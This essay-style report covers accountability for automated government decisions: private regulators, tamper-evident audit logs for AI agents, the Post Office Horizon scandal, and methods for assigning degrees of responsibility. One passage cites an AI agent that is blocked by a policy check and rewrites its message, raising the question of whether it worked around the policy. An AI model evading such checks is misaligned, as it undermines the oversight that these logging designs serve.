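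Companies could switch regulators, but in theory they couldn't find a laxer one, because every regulator would have to achieve the outcomes the government sets to keep its licence. Regulators would therefore compete on cost and efficiency. A regulator could work in several countries, each deciding for itself whether to license it. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the market can't support several competing regulators if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI.

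A company that picks and pays its own regulator resembles the Gujarat plants that picked and paid their own auditors, who then reported false passes. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat that a regulator could lose its licence, so the government has to be able to measure outcomes. Suppose five private regulators oversee housing offices, and each licence requires an error rate below 1% in the offices' decisions. The government could check 299 random decisions for each regulator and revoke its licence if any were wrong. At twenty minutes per decision, this would take about 500 hours. But a regulator whose clients made errors in only 0.5% of decisions would pass just 22% of the time (0.995²⁹⁹), so the government would need much larger samples and a rule that tolerated a few errors.

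Assigning regulators at random would weaken their incentive to please clients, as it did in Gujarat. It would also remove most of the competition that is supposed to make private regulators innovate.

Several American states have taken up a milder version. On 30 August 2026, California's legislature passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for designating independent verification organisations (outside bodies qualified to assess AI systems), according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. The trade publication CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has signed it, together with a bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors.

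Virginia ordered a study of verification organisations in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for them and sponsored the California bill. Connecticut then passed legislation for a pilot programme, which Fathom describes as the first in the country. In July, DLA Piper (2026) reported that two federal legislators had released a discussion draft under which the government would license these organisations and the developers of the largest AI models would hire them for audits.

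The state schemes are mostly voluntary, but the original proposal depends on compulsion. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described a plan by Fathom under which companies would opt in and receive some protection from liability in return. In a comment on the Connecticut law, Hadfield also spoke of companies opting for the benefits of verification. Such schemes may attract careful companies but let careless ones stay out. Verifying that a system meets a standard is also a narrower job than regulating the company that runs it.

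### People who cannot leave

A driver who distrusts one ride-hailing app can sometimes switch to another. A job applicant can apply elsewhere, but the next employer may use the same vendor's program. A tenant who needs housing benefit has only one housing office and can avoid it only by moving away or giving up the money.

In the delegation model this makes α zero, so the right-hand side of the condition is also zero, and no group with even one member besides the centre is accountable through exit. The problem at the housing office is worse than the formula suggests, because the centre in the model loses money when a member leaves, while the city saves money when a tenant gives up her claim. Creating more housing offices would not help unless tenants could choose between them.

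The housing office itself can leave its vendor. If the vendor has three equally large cities as customers, losing one cuts its sales by a third, but if it has thirty, the loss is about 3%. Cities that bought together and threatened to leave together would have more influence. Shorter contracts would also help, for the same reason a shorter lock-in helps in the model.

Tenants could still choose their overseer if the state, not the housing office, paid several appeals contractors by the case and let each tenant decide which one would hear theirs. A contractor that only compared letters with files would soon lose business. But contractors could also attract tenants by upholding every complaint, so someone would have to re-check a random sample of their decisions against the original records.

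Tenants would also need protection from the confusion that Lieberman found in the Eastern Cape. The simplest rule would require any authority that receives a complaint to take the case or pass it to the right authority within a fixed time, and to tell the tenant which authority has it.

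## Building a record that can be checked

Whichever authority takes the tenant's case will have to rely largely on records that belong to the organisations it is investigating. Anyone with full access to an ordinary log can edit it without leaving a trace. Cryptographic methods can reveal such edits with little overhead, but they can't detect an entry that was false when it was recorded.

### What an outsider has to verify

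An auditable record has to show who made each entry, in what order, whether any entries are missing, and whether anyone has altered them. To judge a decision, an investigator also needs enough detail to reconstruct each step, and the thresholds, policies and program version that applied at the time.

People easily forget to record the rules that applied when a decision was made. Suppose the housing office changes its income threshold on 10 March, and the tenant complains in August about a decision made on 8 March. An investigator who has the tenant's income and payment but not the old threshold can't tell whether the program calculated the payment correctly.

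*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a simple general version of this point. If a rule depends on information that the log never includes, nobody can tell from the log whether anyone broke the rule. For example, if a person must approve every benefit cut but the log has no field for the approver, the log cannot show whether the office complied, however many entries it has.

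Failed attempts belong in the record too. Nian and colleagues describe an AI agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and then gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or worked around it.

### Why four separate logs are not enough

Suppose the supplier in the housing-benefit scheme discovers that it has merged two women's records. According to its log, it sent a correction at 10:02. According to the vendor's log, the program calculated the payment at 10:04 using the old record. An investigator can't tell from the two logs whether the vendor ignored the correction, the supplier's clock was slow, or someone at the supplier added the 10:02 entry a week later.

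*Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists*, a paper on secure logging, describes the same difficulty in networks of independent computers, where the log of the whole system exists only as fragments on different machines and there is often no central authority that everyone trusts to keep a single log. The city could offer to keep one for the housing-benefit scheme, but its own housing office is one of the parties under investigation.

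### Hashes, chains and signatures

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. The widely used SHA-256 method always produces a 256-bit hash, however long the data is. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Here is a chain of three entries in the vendor's log, with invented four-character hashes:

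| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income record arrives for tenant 4471 | none | 3f9a |
| 2 | Program recommends €300 a month | 3f9a | b21c |
| 3 | Recommendation goes to the housing office | b21c | 58e0 |

After the tenant complains, someone at the vendor changes the €300 in entry 2 to €500, so that the housing office will get the blame. The hash of entry 2 is now e77d, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, b21c. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will see that the two don't match.

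A more careful forger would also put e77d into entry 3, which would change that entry's hash to, say, 04d6. The chain would be consistent again, and only someone who had kept the original 58e0 could prove that the chain had changed. A hash chain therefore protects past entries only if someone outside the organisation holds a recent hash.

The chain also doesn't show who wrote the entries. To show this, each organisation uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to produce a digital signature for a hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the vendor signs "entry 3, 58e0" and sends it to the housing office, the office can later show an investigator that the vendor had committed itself to that history. *Threshold Logical Clocks for Asynchronous Distributed Coordination and Consensus* (2019) calls such evidence "transferable", because the people who receive it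 can check it for themselves.

Hashes can also record which rules were in force. If every entry includes a hash of the file containing the thresholds, the office can't later substitute a different file without causing a mismatch. Someone still has to keep the original file, because nobody can reconstruct it from the hash.

### Proving one entry among a million

An outsider checking an early entry in a hash chain against the latest hash has to process every entry in between. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. In an example from transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, four records have the hashes A, B, D and F. Hashing A and B together gives C, hashing D and F together gives G, and hashing C and G together gives H, the tree head. Changing any of the four records changes H.

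To prove that the first record is in the tree, the log keeper supplies only B and G. The outsider hashes the record to get A, combines A with B to get C, and combines C with G. If the result equals the H that the log keeper signed, the record was in the tree.

A log of four records needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of n records therefore needs about log₂ n hashes. Twenty hashes are enough for a million records, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes.

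Checking that one decision is in a month's log of 10,000 housing decisions takes only 14 hashes, which would fit in a printed code that the office could send to each tenant. A tenants' association could check the code without seeing anyone else's data. The check would also reveal any letter missing from the log, so tenants would help to check that the log was complete.

A tree head proves what the log contained when the keeper signed it. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, add that the keeper must be able to prove that old entries are still present and that today's log is consistent with earlier versions. Their tree-based design makes both proofs short. In tests, they recorded more than 1,750 events a second, so recording a month of housing decisions would take about six seconds.

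### Two histories of the same month

A log keeper can also cheat by keeping two logs. Suppose the vendor shows the city a log for March in which a faulty version of the program made the decisions, and shows the tenants' association another in which a corrected version made them. Both logs have valid chains and signatures, so neither reader can detect the deception alone. But if they compare the signed tree heads, they will see that the vendor signed two different histories of the same month.

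Readers may not know one another, so an independent witness can collect the signed heads and compare them. A public auditor could do this for the housing-benefit scheme. The witness doesn't need to see the entries, which keeps the work light and protects the tenants' privacy.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested how much each layer of protection adds. They tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions for each type of attack. A hash chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only changes to the last entry, which has no successor. Adding Merkle trees closed that gap, but neither layer revealed any of the ten false second histories. The researchers could detect those only after publishing each tree head on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

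Publishing on a blockchain is useful when the parties can't agree on a witness. If they can, using that witness may be simpler and cheaper, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge.

### What PeerReview guarantees

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, combined chains, signatures and witnesses into a system for computers that belong to organisations that may not trust one another. It works as follows:

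1. Each computer keeps a hash-chained log of every message it sends or receives.
2. The sender attaches a signed hash of its log to each message, and the recipient returns a signed hash of its own log. Each then has evidence that the other logged the message.
3. Other computers act as witnesses. They collect these signed hashes and check that they all belong to a single chain.
4. The witnesses run a reference copy of the software on the logged inputs. If the outputs differ from those in the log, they have proof of a fault.
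5. If a computer doesn't answer, the others treat it as suspect until it does.

The system gives two guarantees. First, if a computer breaks the rules in a way that affects a correctly working one, the correct computers will eventually either have proof against the offender or an accomplice, or mark one of them as permanently suspect. Second, no correct computer will ever face valid proof of misconduct or permanent suspicion. Where fines depend on the record, the second guarantee matters as much as the first because it lets an innocent organisation clear itself.

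Both guarantees assume that messages eventually arrive, that nobody can forge signatures, and that the software always produces the same output from the same input. They also assume that each group of a computer and its witnesses has at least one member that is honest and working correctly. An offender can escape detection if all its witnesses collude with it.

Haeberlen and colleagues calculate how many witnesses this takes. With N computers, of which at most a fraction φ are faulty, certainty requires φN witnesses for each. If the designers accept a small probability P that some computer somewhere has only faulty witnesses, the number falls to

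ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ

rounded up. Suppose a fifth of the computers may be faulty and P is 1%. A network of 100 computers then needs 6 witnesses for each computer instead of 20, and a network of 1,000 needs 8 instead of 200. The number of messages still limits the full guarantee to networks of a few hundred computers. *TNIC* (2025) adapts the scheme to trusted network hardware in order to reduce that number.

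Unlike a caseworker's decision, an automated one can be re-run, though this is harder with language models, which can give different answers to the same question. According to *AUDITA* (2026), a later system called CSAR dealt with randomness by logging the random choices as well as the inputs.

PeerReview also checks only whether software did what its designers specified. If the housing vendor's program received the merged income record and correctly calculated €300 from it, the witnesses would clear the vendor. They might clear the supplier too if its matching program was designed to merge any two records with the same name and date of birth. Haeberlen and colleagues describe this as the difference between the letter and the spirit of the law.

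### Linking entries across organisations

Organisations can agree on the order of their log entries without trusting each other's clocks. *Secure History Preservation Through Timeline Entanglement* proposes that each organisation regularly copy the others' signed hashes into its own log. If entry 900 in the housing office's log contains the vendor's hash for its entry 5,000, the vendor's first 5,000 entries must be older than the office's entry 900. The vendor can no longer change them without contradicting the office's log.

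If the supplier and the vendor had exchanged hashes every minute, they could use them to settle the dispute over the 10:02 correction. If the correction was missing from the history the supplier had committed to by 10:03, someone added it later.

The exchange establishes the order of entries but doesn't show which ones concern the same tenant, so each entry can also cite the hash of the entry that led to it. In the Agent Flight Recorder, an AI agent that acts at another agent's request records the hash of that request, the requesting agent's identity and how much authority the requesting agent delegated.

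The same method would let an investigator trace one tenant through the housing-benefit scheme:

1. The appeals contractor's decision cites the entry for the housing office's letter.
2. The letter's entry cites the vendor's recommendation.
3. The recommendation cites the income record from the supplier.
4. The income record cites the two source records that the supplier merged.

If the vendor refused to hand over its entry, the investigator would still have the entry's hash from the housing office's log. The investigator could use the hash to show that the entry had existed and to detect a substitute, but not to recover what the entry contained. A regulator would therefore need the power to demand the contents, and each organisation would need to be under a duty to keep them.

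### Three designs for AI agents

A consensus report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), with more than 100 contributors, sets priorities for AI safety research. A companion report includes auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Engineers have already built several systems to provide these two properties.

Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that checks each action an agent proposes, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Flight Recorder only keeps a record. Nguyen and Husain's *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) combines a log with checks on the identity, software and permissions of agents from other organisations.

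| System | What it records | Median or mean time | What remains unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Tool, full arguments, output, time and policy decision | 8.3 milliseconds per action, including the policy check | The full chain of people and agents who delegated the task |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Proposed action, policy version and verdict, human approval, execution, effects, sources, software versions, delegation | 0.048 milliseconds per event | Actions that bypass the recorder, and anything written after an attacker takes over |
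| Agent Trust Infrastructure | Agent, model, time, tool and a hash of the arguments | 0.174 milliseconds per request for all checks, of which the log takes about 0.024 | Deletions from the end of the log, and a new history signed with a stolen key |

The three times measure different amounts of work, so they don't show which design is fastest. But all three are much shorter than a call to a language model, which usually takes seconds. The Flight Recorder uses 512 bytes per event, so four entries for each of the 10,000 monthly housing decisions would take up about 20 megabytes a month. Publishing the tree heads on a low-cost blockchain would cost less than a dollar a month at the researchers' estimated prices, so expense is not a good reason to keep a log that anyone can alter.

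The designs also differ in what an investigator could reconstruct. Nguyen and Husain's log keeps only a hash of each action's arguments. This protects private data, but an investigator can't use the log to find out what happened unless someone has kept the originals. The log also records only actions that the system allowed, so the history of the rewritten email would be incomplete. It does not yet record who delegated a task to whom.

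The Flight Recorder's separate fields make it easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search of an ordinary log for the relevant safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of the structured record returned only the correct one. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and compared their system with a very basic log, so the advantage in real investigations is probably smaller.

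According to *AUDITA*, a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force specifies hash-chained records for AI agents. The draft makes signatures optional, so an organisation that left them out could deny having written an entry.

### What a sealed record cannot show

Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Its log would be complete and signed, but the reading would be wrong. An investigator would need readings from other stations or a satellite image to discover the error. Similarly, the tenant's merged income record would pass every check on the log.

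Logs also miss influence that nobody records. If a manager phoned the appeals contractor and asked it to uphold fewer complaints, the contractor's log would show properly signed rejections but not the call. Software can bypass a recorder too. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the program that carries out an agent's actions on secure hardware, so that outsiders can confirm it is the approved version. That would make the recorder harder to bypass, but it wouldn't detect a phone call.

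Anyone who steals the vendor's signing key could write a false history and sign it, and so could the vendor. Witnesses who already hold signed hashes of the log (tree heads) could detect any change to older entries, but not false new ones. If the vendor makes one entry a second and sends out a tree head every 100 entries, an attacker has up to 100 seconds to alter the latest entries.

The reason recorded in a log may not be the real reason for a decision. A caseworker can select "income verified" without opening the file, and a language model can write a plausible explanation that had no influence on its answer. The Flight Recorder leaves out models' written reasoning, partly because it varies between providers and may be confidential. Details that are harder to invent, such as timestamps, may be more informative. If the system records that the caseworker approved the cut four seconds after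 opening the file, an investigator has good reason to doubt that anyone verified the income.

Permanent records also conflict with people's right under the GDPR to have personal data deleted in certain circumstances, because removing an entry would break the chain. The Flight Recorder avoids this by keeping only hashes and basic details in the chain and storing the encrypted contents elsewhere. To erase the contents, the organisation destroys the key that decrypts them.

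This is complicated because the system derives the keys for a batch of entries from one batch key. The organisation also has to destroy or replace that key without losing access to everyone else's entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that the result satisfies the GDPR. Compliance may depend on whether someone could still link the remaining details to a person.

Deletion can also destroy evidence that another person needs. If one of the two women with merged records had her data erased, the other might no longer be able to prove what went wrong. The GDPR allows an organisation to keep data it needs for legal claims, but that helps only if someone realises before the data is erased that there may be a claim.

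### The Post Office Horizon case

The British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Software errors sometimes made money appear to be missing from a branch when none was. According to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025), some Fujitsu employees knew this before the rollout. Postmasters began to complain almost at once, but the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

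The Post Office made postmasters pay for the apparent shortfalls and prosecuted many of them. British courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and by 2025 about 10,000 people were eligible to claim compensation. Families attributed 13 suicides to the false shortfalls. The inquiry could not establish the cause of each death but considered the connection a real possibility.

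In December 2019 the High Court found that errors in the Horizon system had caused false shortfalls many times and that Horizon did not alert postmasters to them (judgment made available by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2026). The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 errors with lasting effects on branch accounts.

A postmaster accused of theft therefore saw a shortfall but no sign of the error behind it. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the information that might have explained the shortfall, but it was incomplete. In many years the Post Office issued more than 100,000 corrections to branch accounts, yet for most of Horizon's life there were no figures showing how many resulted from software errors. Fujitsu did not keep full records of the faults that postmasters' complaints had uncovered.

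The Post Office also passed up a chance to investigate. In July 2016 its chief executive asked for a point-by-point response to an article about Horizon and one postmaster's conviction. Later that day, the staff who were to look into it were told to stand down. That month the Post Office's lawyers were still writing that human error or dishonesty in branches was the most likely cause of shortfalls.

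A hash chain would not have prevented these convictions. It would have proved that nobody had altered the shortfall since Horizon calculated it, which might have made the false figure more convincing in court. Postmasters needed to inspect evidence about the system itself, including fault reports, corrections and similar complaints from other branches. If Fujitsu had been required to enter every fault report in a log that outsiders could check, and to give the person reporting it a signed receipt, telling each postmaster's lawyer that the data was reliable would have been much harder.

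Tenants would need the same access. An organisation that relies on its records against someone should have to disclose the known faults in the system that produced them, along with that person's own entries. It should also have to keep this evidence for much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. The High Court was examining errors that went back to 2000, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes delays in reviewing about 100 benefit-fraud prosecutions of subpostmasters.

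## Dividing responsibility among many decision-makers

Four organisations each contributed to the wrong letter in the housing-benefit case, so even a complete record would not identify a single responsible party. It is easiest to assign responsibilities before anything goes wrong, through laws, contracts and named owners. Afterwards, investigators can use formal methods to work out how far each party's acts caused the harm. But these methods need a specific event to explain, and their results depend heavily on what duties each party had.

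### Many hands and longer chains

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of blaming any one person for a joint decision. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or by blaming everyone together. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson rejected both responses and preferred to ask what each person caused and whether that person could have acted otherwise.

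In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejects the common excuse that someone else would have done the same thing, because if it excuses one person, it excuses everyone involved, and then nobody is responsible. Ignorance is also a poor excuse when an official should have expected that kind of mistake. For example, a supplier that matches tenants by name and date of birth can know that it will confuse some of them, even if it can't predict which ones.

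In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) summarises the other three: developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software without accepting liability for it. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies all four to a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

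*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that supply chains make the problem worse. Companies now often build products from services that run on their suppliers' computers, and the suppliers can change those services at any time. A company generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those companies deal with, but little about the rest of the chain. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon".

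Risk assessment requires knowledge of both how a system was built and how people use it, which is hard to get when each organization sees only part of the supply chain. A model developer may not know that a city uses its model to set benefits, and the city may not know how the developer tested it. Faults also spread along the chain. If a facial recognition service works badly for some groups, so will every application that relies on it, and the companies behind those applications may struggle to find out why.

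The organisation best able to fix a fault may have the least legal responsibility for it. A large provider depends little on any one customer, so it can offer a take-it-or-leave-it contract that disclaims liability for what happens when customers use its service.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a risk can arise from the way two components interact, so that neither supplier would find it by testing its own part. It proposes allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. These criteria are sensible, but they can point to different parties. In the housing-benefit scheme, the supplier made the error, while the housing office had the most control over the decision and the appeals contractor had the last chance to catch it.

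### A named owner for each step

Thompson recommends choosing specific people in advance to monitor an organisation's structure and correct its defects. If they fail, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many others contributed to a disaster. These overseers need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organisation best usually have friends in it.

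The housing-benefit scheme could assign its steps like this:

| Step | Owner | A duty that an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Match income and tenancy records | Data supplier | Compare addresses and flag uncertain matches |
| Calculate the payment | Software vendor | Apply the current rules and disclose known faults |
| Send the decision | Housing office | Have a person check every reduction against the original records |
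| Hear the appeal | Appeals contractor | Obtain the original records, not just the file |
| Make the steps work together | A named city official | Trace a monthly sample of decisions from source records to letter |

The last row matters most because it covers the gaps between the other four. The official would need the authority to make any of the four organisations change its procedures.

Contracts can give the owners a financial reason to do their jobs. Suppose comparing addresses costs the supplier 10 cents a record, or €1,000 a month, and would prevent 80 of the 100 wrong letters. If each wrong letter costs a tenant €200, the check saves tenants €16,000 in the first month. If the supplier is charged €12.50 for each wrong letter, it breaks even on the check by avoiding 80 × €12.50 = €1,000 in charges. If investigators trace only one wrong letter in ten back to the supplier, the charge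 has to be €125.

Contracts do not necessarily settle who is legally responsible. Cobbe and colleagues describe a series of data protection cases in which the EU's Court of Justice looked at who actually influenced the use of personal data, whatever the contracts said. Several organisations can be responsible at once, each generally only for the parts of the process it influences. The supplier could therefore be responsible for merging the records but not for the appeal.

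### How the AI Act moves duties along the chain

The EU's AI Act gives most of the duties for a high-risk system to its provider. By the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a city that commissions an AI program and puts it into service under its own name is a provider from the start. A city that buys a finished product is normally just the operator, but that can change. The current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* makes an operator, distributor, importer or other third party the provider if it does any of the following:

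- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use, although a contract may allocate the duties differently;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

If a housing office buys a general-purpose AI system to draft letters and then uses it to decide who qualifies for benefits, the office would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to meet testing and documentation requirements, even though it didn't build the system and may not be able to inspect it.

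Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft Act for this reason, arguing that the new provider could not comply, while the company that built and controlled the technology would have no obligations. The current text partly addresses this criticism. The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must cooperate with the new one. Since the 2026 amendments, the article has specified that this cooperation includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving access for testing.

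However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of use might therefore leave the housing office with a provider's duties but without the documents it needs to fulfil them. This exemption protects developers from customers who ignore their instructions, but it also gives every developer a reason to include the sentence.

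Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the suppliers of its components and services. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts.

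These rules fit the housing-benefit chain poorly. The data supplier contracts with the city, so it may have no agreement with the vendor, and the appeals contractor supplies nothing to the vendor's system. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes four kinds of organisation: those that build a general model, adapt it, integrate it into a product, or use it. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real chains are often much more complex than the roles the Act defines. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) adds that researchers have little evidence about who supplies whom.

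### Degrees of responsibility

Knowing who had which duty does not establish who caused a particular harm. Under the simplest test, a party caused the harm if it would not have happened without that party's act. This test fails when there were more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single voter made the difference, so by this test nobody caused the victory.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by asking how much else would have to change before one party's act became decisive. They define a party's degree of responsibility as

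1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed. A party whose act was not a cause has a degree of 0.

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before a given voter's choice became decisive. So k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, every voter on the winning side is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The five losing voters have a degree of 0.

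Suppose the tenant's payment was too low because of two errors, the supplier's merged record and a threshold the housing office had entered wrongly, and either alone would have cost her the same 200 euros. Correcting one error would not have helped her unless someone also corrected the other, so k is 1 for both the supplier and the housing office, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the merged record had been the only error, the supplier's degree would be 1. The contractor's would also be 1 if checking the original records on appeal would have restored the payment.

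The degrees of responsibility add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and 6 in the 6–5 election, rather than 1, so a court could not use them directly as shares of compensation.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility because blame depends on what a party knew, or should have known. They define blame as the responsibility a person could expect to bear, given what that person knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, but nobody knows which rifle has the live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

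If the housing office skips a check when it reasonably believes that 1% of records are wrong, and the check would have caught any error, its degree of blame is 0.01 per file. If the supplier has warned it that half the records in a batch are wrong, its degree of blame rises to 0.5 for each file in that batch.

The formula fits people's judgements fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the formula was better than two simpler models at predicting how people assigned responsibility within groups. It also resembles existing legal reasoning. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the underlying definition of causation with a tort-law test for whether an act was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. But the formula excludes intentions and the alternatives a party had by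 design, so it cannot settle moral responsibility by itself.

### Looking for a single culprit

Most work on automating attribution has looked for a single culprit. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating AI agents. Three experts labelled each log with the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong. The work took them 84 hours, and each was initially unsure about 15–30% of the labels.

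The researchers then asked language models to do the same. The best results were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

However, a better model would not fix the labels. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have saved the task, and when there are several decisive mistakes, the Who&When labels identify only the earliest. Under that rule, only the data supplier would be held responsible in the housing case, and the appeals contractor could keep rejecting valid complaints without ever appearing in the results. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar criticism and offers a new set of logs that allows several explanations of each failure.

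### Signed messages, a duty list and replay

The most complete attempt so far is Audita, a system for accidents involving AI agents, robots and the people who supervise them. *AUDITA* describes how it combines a secure record with Chockler and Halpern's measure:

1. Each party signs its messages. Every message cites the earlier messages that prompted it and states the effect it should have.
2. A separate list records each party's duties, so that a failure to act, such as a stop command that nobody sent, also counts as evidence.
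3. After an accident, Audita traces the citations backwards and discards any message whose effect never reached the outcome.
4. It calculates a degree of responsibility for the remaining messages and omissions.
5. It re-runs the events without each suspected cause and reports the cause only if that would have reduced the risk of the accident by a set margin.

Audita finds a party culpable only if it breached a duty and the breach helped cause the harm. An operator that skipped a required check would therefore be in breach but not culpable for an accident that the check couldn't have prevented. If entries are missing, Audita reports a range. If someone had deleted the housing office's wrong threshold from the record, for example, the supplier's degree would be between 1/2 and 1.

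In the main test, several AI agents solved school mathematics problems together, and the researchers introduced faults. They measured responsibility error, the total gap between the degrees of responsibility a method reported and the true degrees. Audita's error was 0.159 without access to the correct answers, compared with 0.589 for an AI judge that read the log and named one agent as responsible. Without the duty list, Audita's error rose to 0.408.

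The comparison favours Audita because the researchers calculated the "true" degrees using the same measure and the same kind of duties that Audita uses. The judge also had no way to report shared responsibility. According to the paper, 95–98% of harmful incidents had joint causes, although one of its three counts, 43 of 47, is 91%. Typically, one agent made a mistake and another, whose duty was to combine the answers properly, let it through.

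The judges showed a more serious weakness in simulated robot accidents. They named a culprit in all 300 cases where nobody was at fault, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none", while Audita named nobody in those cases. In other cases, a worker was hurt during maintenance because one party failed to send a stop command. Unless the researchers listed that party as a candidate, the judges blamed an innocent party in 67–100% of runs. These judges used an open model from 2024, and a stronger one might do better.

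### What Audita needs and what it cannot establish

Audita's guarantees require that investigators can re-run the system exactly, that all influence between the parties passes through the record, and that nobody steals a signing key. The vendor's program might meet the first condition, but the office's caseworkers would not. Where exact replay is impossible, as with many commercial AI services, Audita has to repeat the run many times and estimate the probabilities. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can replay, it identified the right agent 41% of the time, no better than the AI judges.

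To test the second assumption, the researchers left 31% of the coordination between agents unrecorded. This hid 15.7% of the responsibility, but Audita never overstated anyone else's share.

A dishonest insider with a valid key can also arrange events so that an innocent party becomes a real cause of the harm. This worked in all 600 simulated attempts. Audita identified the insider each time and never found the innocent party culpable, because that party had breached no duty. This is a strong reason to assess causation and fault separately.

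The separation also gives great power to whoever writes the duty list. When the researchers changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. The appeals contractor, for example, is culpable if its duty is to confirm that the payment is correct, but not if its duty is to confirm that the letter agrees with the file. The tenants should therefore have a say in the list before anyone uses it.

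The paper also proves that a record alone cannot certify all guilt, where "guilt" includes any wrong answer that caused harm. Suppose a party makes an honest error, following every rule but giving a wrong answer that causes harm. A test that catches every harmful wrong answer must condemn this party, so it cannot also guarantee that no party is condemned for following the rules. Catching every such error would also require working out the right answer, which means doing the original task again.

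The supplier's merged records could be such an error if its duties allowed it to match people by name and date of birth. Whether to call this guilt is a choice. Under negligence rules, a party that met its duties isn't at fault, but the tenant has still lost 200 euros a month. She should be able to get the money back without proving that anyone was at fault.

Long chains are also a practical problem because each additional message or omission under consideration roughly doubles the calculation time. The calculation takes about 0.9 seconds for 8 of them and 62 seconds for 14. At that rate, 30 would take about 47 days. The evidence for Audita so far comes entirely from simulations and mathematics problems.

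### Discrimination without an incident

Audita requires an event that happens at a particular time, and its designers exclude harm that builds up gradually, which rules out much discrimination. An investigator could find merged records one by one because each is a separate mistake. But if the vendor's program gives a slightly worse score to anyone who has moved recently, and one group of tenants moves more often than others, the program could calculate every score correctly and still put that group at a disadvantage.

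Suppose the program makes 500 decisions about this group in a month and refuses 70, while it refuses 10% of otherwise similar tenants. At that rate it would have refused 50. The difference of 20 is about three standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But nobody can tell which 20 of the 70 would otherwise have received the benefit, so the probability for any one of them is 20/70, or about 29%. A court that asked each tenant to show that the score was probably the reason she was refused would reject all 70 claims.

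Only statistics for the whole group can reveal this harm, as the impact ratios in New York's hiring audits are meant to do. Such statistics can also help to divide responsibility. An investigator could re-run the month's decisions with one part of the process changed at a time:

| Change | Extra refusals that remain | Extra refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| Replace the vendor's score | 8 | 12 |
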